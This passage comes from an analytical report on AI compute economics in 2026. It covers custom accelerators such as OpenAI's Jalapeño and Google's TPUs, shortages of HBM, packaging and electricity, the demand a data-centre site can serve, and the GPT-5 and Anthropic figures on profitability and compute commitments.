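Using less energy adds only modestly to the saving. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced 1.7 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300, so a 700-watt Jalapeño saves a little under half a kilowatt. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $330 a year, or $1,300 over four years. But if the company can't get more electricity, each kilowatt it saves can run another chip, and the gain is whatever that chip earns. Shan and colleagues say that power, not money, currently limits OpenAI, which is why it designed Jalapeño for performance per watt.

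A custom chip can also lower the price of the GPUs a company still buys. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that a credible choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline". SemiAnalysis similarly argued that customers gain from adopting TPUs even before they switch one on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. A 1% discount on that would be worth $6 billion, 12 times the estimated cost of designing a chip. For a very large buyer, this benefit could exceed everything in the break-even rule, but outsiders can't check it because the discounts are secret.

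The rule also depends on the alternative. A company that can rent or buy Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips should compare its own design with those. If Google and Amazon pass on part of their savings, the company gains less from its own design than a comparison with Nvidia suggests.

### Late, cancelled and outdated chips

A design can fail because the company's needs change while engineers are working on it. Meta started its first accelerator, MTIA, in 2020 to rank posts and advertisements, and planned to deploy it fully in 2022. By then, according to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, the chip was less viable and Meta decided not to use it widely. Dataconomy reports that an early Meta inference chip, probably the same one, did badly in small-scale tests and that Meta bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Language models change faster than ranking systems,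 so a designer who fixes a chip's balance of memory and arithmetic today has to guess what models will need in three or more years.

Meta later cancelled Olympus, a more ambitious chip intended for training. News of the decision came out in February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Ma and colleagues attribute the cancellation to an overly aggressive design for the chip's packaging and surrounding system, and to software that was far from ready. Olympus was meant to use technology from Rivos, a start-up Meta had bought the year before for more than $2.5 billion. Meta now plans to use that technology in a chip called Phoebe. Phoebe won't reach tape-out until 2028, and some employees believe Meta could cancel it too. Frequent changes of plan have also damaged Meta's position with suppliers, some of which now prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's designs.

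Delays are more common than cancellations. Wccftech, citing The Information, reported that design revisions had delayed mass production of Microsoft's Braga chip by up to six months, to 2026, and that the chip was slower than the Nvidia generation already on sale. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* reported that the launch of OpenAI's chip had also slipped, from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest, and that OpenAI had wanted more power, and sooner, than Broadcom could deliver.

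A delay can cost more than designing the chip. If a company planned to install 100,000 custom chips but has to buy GPUs for that year instead, it loses a saving of $9,600 per chip, or $960 million in total. GPUs also improve during the delay. If Nvidia's next GPU does the same work for half the money, work that cost $25,600 would cost $12,800, which is less than the $16,000 for a custom chip. Improvements between generations can be large. Using results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July 2026, Shan and colleagues put Vera Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times the GB200's, though the gain per dollar also depends on what Nvidia charges.

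A company that designs its own chip still faces the shortages that affect GPUs. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin use the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, the same kind of packaging and the same type of HBM. If those are sold out, a custom chip may change which company gets them, but it doesn't increase the supply. Using a different manufacturer could ease part of the problem. Liu reports in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that Anthropic has talked to Samsung about making its chip.

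### The routes companies have taken

Google has used TPUs for more than a decade, and in April 2026 it extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2031 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*). Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. A new design costing half a billion dollars would equal about 4% of that. Google also uses the chips for its own models and products and rents them to cloud customers, so if one use needs fewer chips than expected, another can take them.

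Anthropic has so far relied on other companies' chip designs. It runs Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about one million Trainium2 chips were running at two Amazon sites built for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and about half of Anthropic's future computing commitments involve Google's TPUs. Using suppliers' chips gives Anthropic much of the benefit of custom chips without the cost of designing them, and it can move work between suppliers. However, it needs software for several kinds of chip, and what it pays includes profit for companies that also compete with it.

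At this scale, the break-even rule favours Anthropic designing its own chip, since saving $5,000 on each of a million chips would save $5 billion. In April 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had no chip design or dedicated team and might decide only to buy chips. By August it was hiring engineers to design chips and models together, and called this the latest step in its multi-chip strategy (The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*). Unless Anthropic moves much faster than OpenAI did, its chip won't serve many users before 2029.

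OpenAI uses its own chip alongside ones it buys or rents. Friar lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras among its suppliers, and writes that OpenAI uses premium systems where capability matters most and cheaper ones where scale and cost matter more. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs. Parekh points out that after renting some in 2025, OpenAI signed a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. That sequence fits the idea that OpenAI uses rival chips to bargain, but doesn't prove it.

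Meta's own chip programme has fallen behind, so it is turning to other companies' chips. It has agreed to rent Google's TPUs for several years and planned to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

Smaller firms mostly rent chips rather than design their own. Google's TPU customers in 2025 included Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, and the much larger Apple. Renting spreads Google's design cost across its customers, but Google decides which chips to offer them. TechRadar reported that the TPUs OpenAI rented that year were not Google's most advanced.

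### Who can use each chip

Access to custom chips widened during 2026. The table shows the position in early December.

| Chip | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Anyone who can pay and meets export rules, by purchase or rental |
| Google TPU | Google Cloud customers; large buyers of whole systems; Oracle's cloud customers from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | AWS customers; outside buyers of Trainium3 from 2027 |
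| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft's own services; Microsoft is seeking outside customers |
| Meta MTIA | Meta's own services |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI only |

Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed outside sales of Trainium3 on an earnings call. Xie and colleagues think rivals' markups are so large that Amazon can undercut them. Anthropic has reportedly discussed renting Maia chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

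OpenAI has less reason to sell its chip. In August 2026, its head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company needed so many Jalapeño chips that it couldn't imagine when it could sell any to others. In late September, OpenAI said that the chip was for internal use and that it would have its "hands full" with it for "a good long time", but left open a wider rollout later (Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*). The public can therefore use Jalapeño only through OpenAI's products, so rivals can't rent it and universities can't run open-weight models on it.

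### Lower prices or higher margins

The companies that design chips say customers will benefit. OpenAI presented Jalapeño as a way to make its models more affordable, and Friar writes that the company will pass efficiency gains on to users. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reports Jassy's claim that Trainium2 gives customers 30–40% more for their money than other options. If that is right, a developer who rents Trainium2 pays 23–29% less for the same work.

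The same companies tell investors that the chips will raise profits. In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Trainium would help Amazon lower customers' costs. He also wrote that, at scale, it would save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to the operating margin. Both can be true because Amazon can keep part of the saving and pass on the rest.

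Cloud profits have grown, but this doesn't prove that custom chips were the cause. AWS's operating margin rose from about 33% in the second quarter of 2025 to 39% a year later, based on the figures in Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*. Google Cloud's rose from about 24% to 36% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the figures Parekh cites. Both businesses also rent out GPUs and sell storage and software, and strong demand for AI computing would have helped them anyway. Competition hasn't visibly hurt Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue reached a record $115.8 billion in November 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing strategy.

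Most users would hardly notice the saving even if a company passed all of it on. Spread over four years of continuous use, $9,600 per chip is about $0.27 an hour, or 15% of the $1.86 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own a GB200. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6 costs $0.09 per million output tokens to serve, so a 15% cut would save a little over one cent, while Moonshot charged $4. But a company with 100,000 chips would gain $960 million by keeping the saving.

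How much of the saving reaches customers probably depends on competition and spare capacity. A provider that already has more requests than it can serve gains nothing by cutting its price. It may instead use the cheaper chips to offer faster answers or higher usage limits. The developer of a closed model controls its price wherever it is sold, whereas several companies can host an open-weight model and compete on price.

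Amazon's Ergo is an early test of custom chips, because Amazon designed both the model and the Trainium chip it runs on. Yet in early December 2026, the cheapest host charged a tenth less than Amazon. Either Trainium's cost advantage on this model is small, or Amazon is keeping the savings rather than lowering its price.

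## Securing memory, power and a site

A company that has chosen a chip design still has to obtain enough chips and find somewhere to run them. Chip output depends on factories for processors and memory, and on the packaging lines that join the two. A site needs electricity, the equipment to deliver it, and permits. A shortage of any one of these can leave the others unused.

### Chips and memory

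An accelerator starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced dies, according to Epoch AI. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC mounts the die and the stacks of HBM side by side on a base that carries data between them, a step called advanced packaging. It controls nearly all of the capacity for this step too. TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so extra orders take months to fill even when the factories have room.

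According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic went into phones and computers. To double their output, the four designers could in principle have outbid phone makers for another 12% of the logic, but other customers used too little packaging and HBM for them to do the same there. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025.

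Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs as tight since 2023, so the 12% share doesn't mean that TSMC had logic capacity to spare. If the designers' use of advanced logic doubled every year and total output stayed the same, their share would reach about half in 2027, and phone makers would be much harder to outbid. The shares are estimates, because Epoch AI infers the number of chips from company revenues, and they leave out other designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

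TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. 王 (2026), in *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升*, a note from the brokerage BOCOM International, forecasts 220,000 at the end of 2027 and 270,000 a year later. This still won't meet all demand. According to the same note, Nvidia's managers expect revenue to grow by more than 70% in the company's next financial year, but think it would at least double if supply were unlimited.

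Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A 10% rise in the price of HBM would therefore add 6.3% to the component cost of a chip, whoever designed it.

Buyers can afford such increases. The four designers' components cost about $53 billion in 2025, while five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment, mostly in data centres. But paying more for memory won't increase the supply until new factories are built, which takes years. Most of the HBM on sale in 2027 will have to come from plants that already exist or are close to opening.

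The companies that make HBM also make the ordinary memory in phones and servers, which was getting scarcer too. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) links AI agents to this shortage. Agents mostly reread text that the model has already processed, and providers often keep the KV caches for that text in ordinary memory between requests.

### Electricity

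The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its latest *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's projection that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. An extra 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 57 gigawatts, of which AI would take about 43.

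Investment has grown much faster than this. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* expected capital spending by the five technology companies to rise by a further 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Yet the agency's central projection for 2030 stayed close to its 2025 projection. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Companies are also spending to relieve these bottlenecks, so IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says growth could be faster after 2030.

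Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. The grid operator must first check whether the local lines and substations can carry the new load, and may have to build more. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The November outlook found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their local grids can support, and that developers won't build all of them.

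More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That is over 40 times the extra power that data centres would draw by 2030, but the queues also contain wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so they are a poor measure of AI demand. The IEA estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect in the near term if grid operators used their existing lines better and offered flexible connections. With a flexible connection, a data centre might agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Such connections suit research and training better than serving, because a company can pause an experiment for an hour more easily than it can pause a chatbot.

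A company can also generate its own power, as OpenAI's partners initially planned to do in Abilene. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants could be supplying data centres, enough for 150–270 sites of 100 megawatts. But orders of gas turbines for data centres rose by 70% in 2025, and GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large turbines. A developer that builds its own plant to avoid waiting for the grid may therefore still have to wait for a turbine.

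Every large site also needs transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to levels that equipment can use. Firms such as Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy make the largest ones to order. These firms also supply power stations and grid projects, so data centres have to compete for transformers even where electricity is plentiful. W.Media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that shortages of turbines and transformers worsened in the year before the IEA's spring 2026 report.

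### Permits and local opposition

W.Media also reports that regulatory delays are slowing grid connections and project approvals. A data centre usually needs permission to use the land, and its turbines and backup diesel generators may need pollution permits. Evaporative cooling can require water rights.

Each application gives opponents a chance to object. Residents may worry about noise, dirty air, water or higher electricity bills, and a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Opponents can speak at planning hearings, pressure local politicians or go to court.

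Delays over permits and court cases are harder to plan for than a late transformer. A manufacturer can quote a delivery date, and a buyer can pay extra for an earlier one, but nobody can say how long a court case will last. If the authorities refuse a permit, the developer has to start again elsewhere, often at the back of another grid queue. Developers therefore tend to pursue several sites at once and drop some later, which is one reason the total of announced projects is a poor guide to future capacity.

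### What a 100-megawatt site can serve

A 100-megawatt site can power about 670 GB200 racks, or 48,000 GPUs, if each rack needs 0.15 megawatts including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's figures of over 100 kilowatts per rack and 20–50% for overheads give at least 0.12–0.15 megawatts. A commenter on *AI 2027*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, expected 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene to need about one gigawatt, or 0.14–0.18 megawatts per 72-chip rack.

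Epoch AI estimates that one of these racks can produce 400,000 output tokens per second when it runs Kimi K2.6 on requests of 8,000 tokens. The whole site then produces about 267 million. If each user gets 35 tokens per second, the speed that Epoch AI assumes users expect, the site can serve

267 million / 35 ≈ 7.6 million

streams at once, where a stream is one answer in progress. That is about 11,400 streams per rack, far more than the rack needs to reach its maximum output.

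With 128,000-token inputs, output falls to about a fortieth of its former level, and the site can serve only 190,000 streams. Each stream's share of the site's power rises from 13 watts to about 530.

The site can serve many more people than it has streams. Someone who gets ten 1,000-token answers a day keeps a stream busy for less than five minutes, so the site could serve over two billion such people if demand were perfectly even. Real demand has peaks, which would reduce that number, and SemiAnalysis' benchmark costs suggest that the throughput estimate could be about five times too high. At a fifth of the throughput, the site would serve about 1.5 million short streams or 38,000 long ones. Even then, ordinary chat on a model of this size takes little power. Agents take much more because their inputs are long and they can work for hours.

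But the fortyfold drop probably exaggerates the cost of agents, because Epoch AI assumes every request is a single turn, with the whole input processed from scratch. Coding agents can usually reuse most of the cache from earlier turns.

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost $3.8 billion, plus $90 million a year. If its owner writes off the $3.8 billion over five years, each month that the finished 100-megawatt site waits for power wastes about $63 million. The chips also fall behind newer ones while they sit idle. Vera Rubin produces 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200, so an owner who can't get more electricity can still raise output several times over by replacing the chips.

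### World capacity and demand

At the end of 2025, the world had about 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of its AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens these chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, and compared the result with several measures of demand.

Google reported that it processed 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion per second. To estimate software engineers' use, Epoch AI drew on reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month and that Apple let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. It applied these rates to the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who used AI daily.

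The table converts everything to output tokens. The figures for Google and for all providers assume that eight of every nine tokens are input.

| Capacity or demand | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Capacity with 8,000-token inputs | 20 billion |
| Capacity with 128,000-token inputs | 500 million |
| Demand at Google | 130 million |
| Demand at all providers | 560 million |
| Demand if engineers used as much as Meta's staff | 200 million |
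| Demand if engineers spent Apple's limit at Kimi prices | 4 billion |

With short inputs, capacity was far larger than any of these measures of demand. But Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows about 3.4 times a year, while token use at Google and across all providers has grown about tenfold a year. Demand is therefore growing about 2.9 times as fast as capacity (10/3.4). At these rates, demand starting at 560 million would overtake capacity starting at 20 billion in a little over three years, or about eight months sooner if only half of the chips served users. With 128,000-token inputs, demand was already higher than capacity, so the date of a shortage depends heavily on how much of the growth comes from agents with long inputs.

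Newer estimates of supply growth differ because they measure different things. Total computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, growth in the total will slow to match. But newer systems have improved most in memory and in the links between chips, which agents depend on. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.6. Even at that higher rate, supply would fall behind demand that grows tenfold a year.

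The demand figures are much weaker evidence than the supply figures. Google's total combines tokens from tiny models that write search summaries with tokens from frontier models that may cost a hundred times as much to run. Cached text also inflates token counts. Downing reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, against 1.4 trillion for humans. Much of the agents' share was text they had sent before, which takes far less computation than new text.

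The estimates for engineers depend on large extrapolations. Apple's $300 is a limit, and most engineers may spend less. That amount also buys five times as many tokens from Kimi K2.6 as from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so the 4 billion tokens in the table would fall to about 800 million at Opus prices. Demand also depends on price. If tokens become scarce, providers can raise prices until some customers stop buying, so a shortage may never appear as a queue of unanswered requests.

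The main argument against a shortage is that models keep getting more efficient. To close a gap of 2.9 times a year, the average token would have to use about a third as much chip time as the year before. That seems possible, because small models such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash have been catching up quickly with larger ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

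But cheaper tokens also make new uses worthwhile, and token use grew tenfold while prices were falling. Efficiency helps most when people are content with what last year's models can do, and much less when they always move to the newest and largest model. Any shortage would therefore probably affect frontier models and long agent sessions first.

The leading developers have also grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue forever. Once a few companies hold most of the chips, their growth depends on total production.

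### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (October 2026) estimated how many AI agents upcoming hardware could run, counting each continuous session of a model like those behind Claude Code as one agent. They assumed that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip production, converted projected HBM shipments for 2025–2027 into GB300-equivalent chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

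These chips could support 33–171 million agents using today's best models. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of a week, they would work as many hours as about 140–700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents, so the estimate depends more on the choice of model than on the uncertainty about hardware.

These are upper limits, because companies will use many of the chips for research and training, and construction delays will keep others switched off. If companies used a fifth of the chips to serve paying customers, those chips could run about 7–34 million frontier agents.

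Li and Bye also doubt that customers would pay for so many tokens. At current API prices, using a fifth of the compute for paid work would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold each year. In that case, companies would have to cut prices or leave chips idle. Epoch AI's token data from May suggested a shortage, whereas this estimate allows for a glut. Both can be right if people want far more tokens than before but will pay much less for each.

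### Which shortage comes first

In 2025, HBM and packaging limited how many accelerators the world could make, and Li and Bye still treated HBM as the bottleneck in October 2026. An individual company may face a different limit, which for OpenAI is power.

Electricity could become the tighter limit for the whole industry in 2027. The BOCOM note forecasts that Nvidia will ship 16.2 million GPUs in the financial year that roughly matches 2027. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, Nvidia's figure for a Rubin site, they would need about 40 gigawatts. It also forecasts that Google and Anthropic will receive another 9 gigawatts of TPUs. Together, one year's chips would need about 49 gigawatts, more than the 43 gigawatts that the IEA projection adds for AI by 2030.

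The comparison is rough because sites rarely draw their full capacity, some new chips will replace old ones, and a brokerage's sales forecast may be too high. But unless the IEA has badly underestimated construction, a large share of these chips would have to replace working ones or wait for a site.

Outsiders can look for signs of either problem:

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A site has power but few racks | Too few chips |
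| Finished chips pile up at the maker or in warehouses | Too little power, or too few buyers |
| A site opens late or in small stages | Late equipment, grid connection or permits |
| A company installs gas turbines | A slow grid connection |
| Rental prices rise, even for old chips | Too few chips that are already running |

Rental prices don't show which input is scarce, because a rented chip comes with a site and electricity. A company short of a site or electricity has to bid for the same machines as one short of chips, which may be why Anthropic leased a rival's Colossus data centre. When rental prices fall while new sites keep opening, a glut is more likely.

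The inventory in Nvidia's accounts is a better clue to what is in short supply. Unfinished chips build up when packaging or memory is short, and finished chips build up when customers can't install them, though they can also build up for other reasons. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the start of 2026, when export rules restricted sales to China. To attribute that stock to a power shortage, we would need to know which customers had ordered the chips and whether their sites were ready.

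## Setting a price that covers training and serving

A provider has to charge enough to pay for both the chips that serve a model and the model's development. Serving costs rise with use, but the provider has already spent the development money by launch and has to earn it back before customers switch to a better model.

Suppose the provider sells V tokens a month at an average price p, and each token costs c to serve. Every month it also spends F on serving people who pay nothing, and O on overheads such as marketing and office staff. If the model sells for T months, the provider recovers a development cost of R when

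T × (V(p − c) − F − O) ≥ R

Better chips and more efficient models lower the serving cost, c, and the training cost, F. The provider has much less control over how long the model stays competitive, T, which depends on how soon a competitor releases a better one.

### GPT-5's four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) did this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5. They published the study with Epoch AI in January and revised it in March, after new information raised their estimate of serving costs. OpenAI's figures are for the whole company, so the study covers everything OpenAI sold between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 11 December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it.

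| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Compute for serving paid and free users | 4 |
| Staff | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |

OpenAI's gross profit, its revenue minus the cost of serving, was about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60–80%. After the other costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, though its result could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 30% of revenue to a profit of 10%. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement, which probably resulted in an overall loss.

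None of this includes research and development. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on it in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Ignoring overheads, GPT-5 earned back $2 billion of that $5 billion. Any one of the following changes would have closed the gap.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Keep selling the model for longer | 10 months instead of 4 |
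| Raise prices and lose no customers | 50% higher |
| Cut the cost of serving | 75% lower |
| Sell more at the same prices and margin | 2.5 times as much |

Competition makes the first two difficult. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and customers facing a 50% price rise could have moved to it.

R is the weak point of the estimate. Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clean way to decide which research belongs to GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion paid for failed experiments, and some will help later models. If R covered only the final training run, at the one-tenth share that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, GPT-5 would have paid for itself four times over. But OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5 without the experiments, and no other product was earning enough to pay for them.

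Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both suggested that individual models are profitable even while their companies lose money. This is possible when development costs grow quickly. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $2 billion the following year, while the company spends $4 billion on its successor. The model has made $1 billion, but the company reports a loss of $2 billion for that year. The study's figures suggest that GPT-5 did not earn back even its own development cost, unless most of the research before its launch belongs to other models.

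### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and an operating loss of $693 million. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, helped by the timing of payments.

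A company can divide its costs by what it bought or by what the purchases were for. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the figures for research and for serving customers, and the last row is the rest of the $17 billion total.

| What Anthropic bought | Cost | What it was for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
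| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | Serving customers | 2.4 |
| Staff | 3.15 | Research and development | 9.7 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | | |
| Other | 1.7 | Other | 4.9 |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing costs for research, but it is more than Anthropic's total spending on compute, so it must also include other research costs, such as researchers' pay.

Anthropic's gross margin was 85%, the headline figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, based on serving costs of $2.4 billion. The same calculation gives about 12% for a year earlier. Part of the rise could come from how Anthropic divides compute costs between serving and research, which use the same chips. But even if all compute spending had gone on serving, the margin would have been 45%, still well above the estimate for GPT-5.

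Anthropic filed an update on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new results, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter compute figure. The third-quarter compute figure, "nearly $10 billion", is from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

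| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.10 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | Nearly 10 | $1.70 | −0.6 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs grew faster than its revenue, and it made an operating loss. It mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. The donation charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

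Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition, arguing that users disliked several of Anthropic's models that year and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

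The press often quotes a "run rate", which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July. The company's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If both figures are right and measure revenue the same way, sales grew little in August and September. A run rate taken during a surge is therefore a poor forecast of the year's revenue.

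### Where the cost of free users goes

OpenAI took in about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to its accounts. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that $8.8 billion of the spending went to serving and about $15 billion to research, which leaves around $10 billion for everything else.

Free users took 40–50% of OpenAI's serving compute. The Information reported that serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion in 2025, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. OpenAI's gross margin for the year was about 33% if the cost of serving free users is included, and about 66% if it isn't.

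A company can defend counting the cost of free use as either marketing or serving. Free use attracts customers, as advertising does, but it uses the same chips and electricity as paid use. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counted free users' compute as sales and marketing in the first half of 2025. Reported marketing costs for those six months were $2 billion, compared with $300 million for all of 2024. In their March revision, they removed this compute from their marketing estimate because they already counted it under serving.

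Two companies' margins are comparable only if both account for the compute cost of free users in the same way. Including that cost matters far more for OpenAI, which runs the most popular free chatbot, than for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

### Paying for capacity in advance

A provider has to reserve chips and sites years before it knows how much computing power its customers will use. If it reserves too little, it has to rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, and if it reserves too much, it pays for idle machines.

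The choice has a simple rule. Let L be the price of a unit of capacity under a long contract and S the price at short notice. One more reserved unit costs L whatever happens, and saves S if demand turns out to be high enough to need it. Reserving more is worthwhile as long as

S × (probability that demand exceeds reserved capacity) > L

If short-term capacity costs twice as much as reserved capacity, the provider's cheapest plan is to reserve until there is only an even chance of needing the last unit, even though some machines will then be idle about half the time. This assumes that short-term capacity is always for sale. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more than the cloud companies would supply, which is a reason to reserve even more.

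Anthropic's update puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The total includes agreements signed after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the payments extend over the next two decades. Other totals have appeared in the press, partly because the October filing gave no overall figure. According to Rijo, it had only the words "more than $" and a blank space, so reporters had to add up the contracts themselves.

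| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $517 billion | Compute deals, as reported by The Information | Parekh |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from major partners | Kahn |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | The same, plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven contracts for services and equipment | Tully |
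| 28 October | Roughly $800 billion | Compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases | Rijo, quoting the filing |

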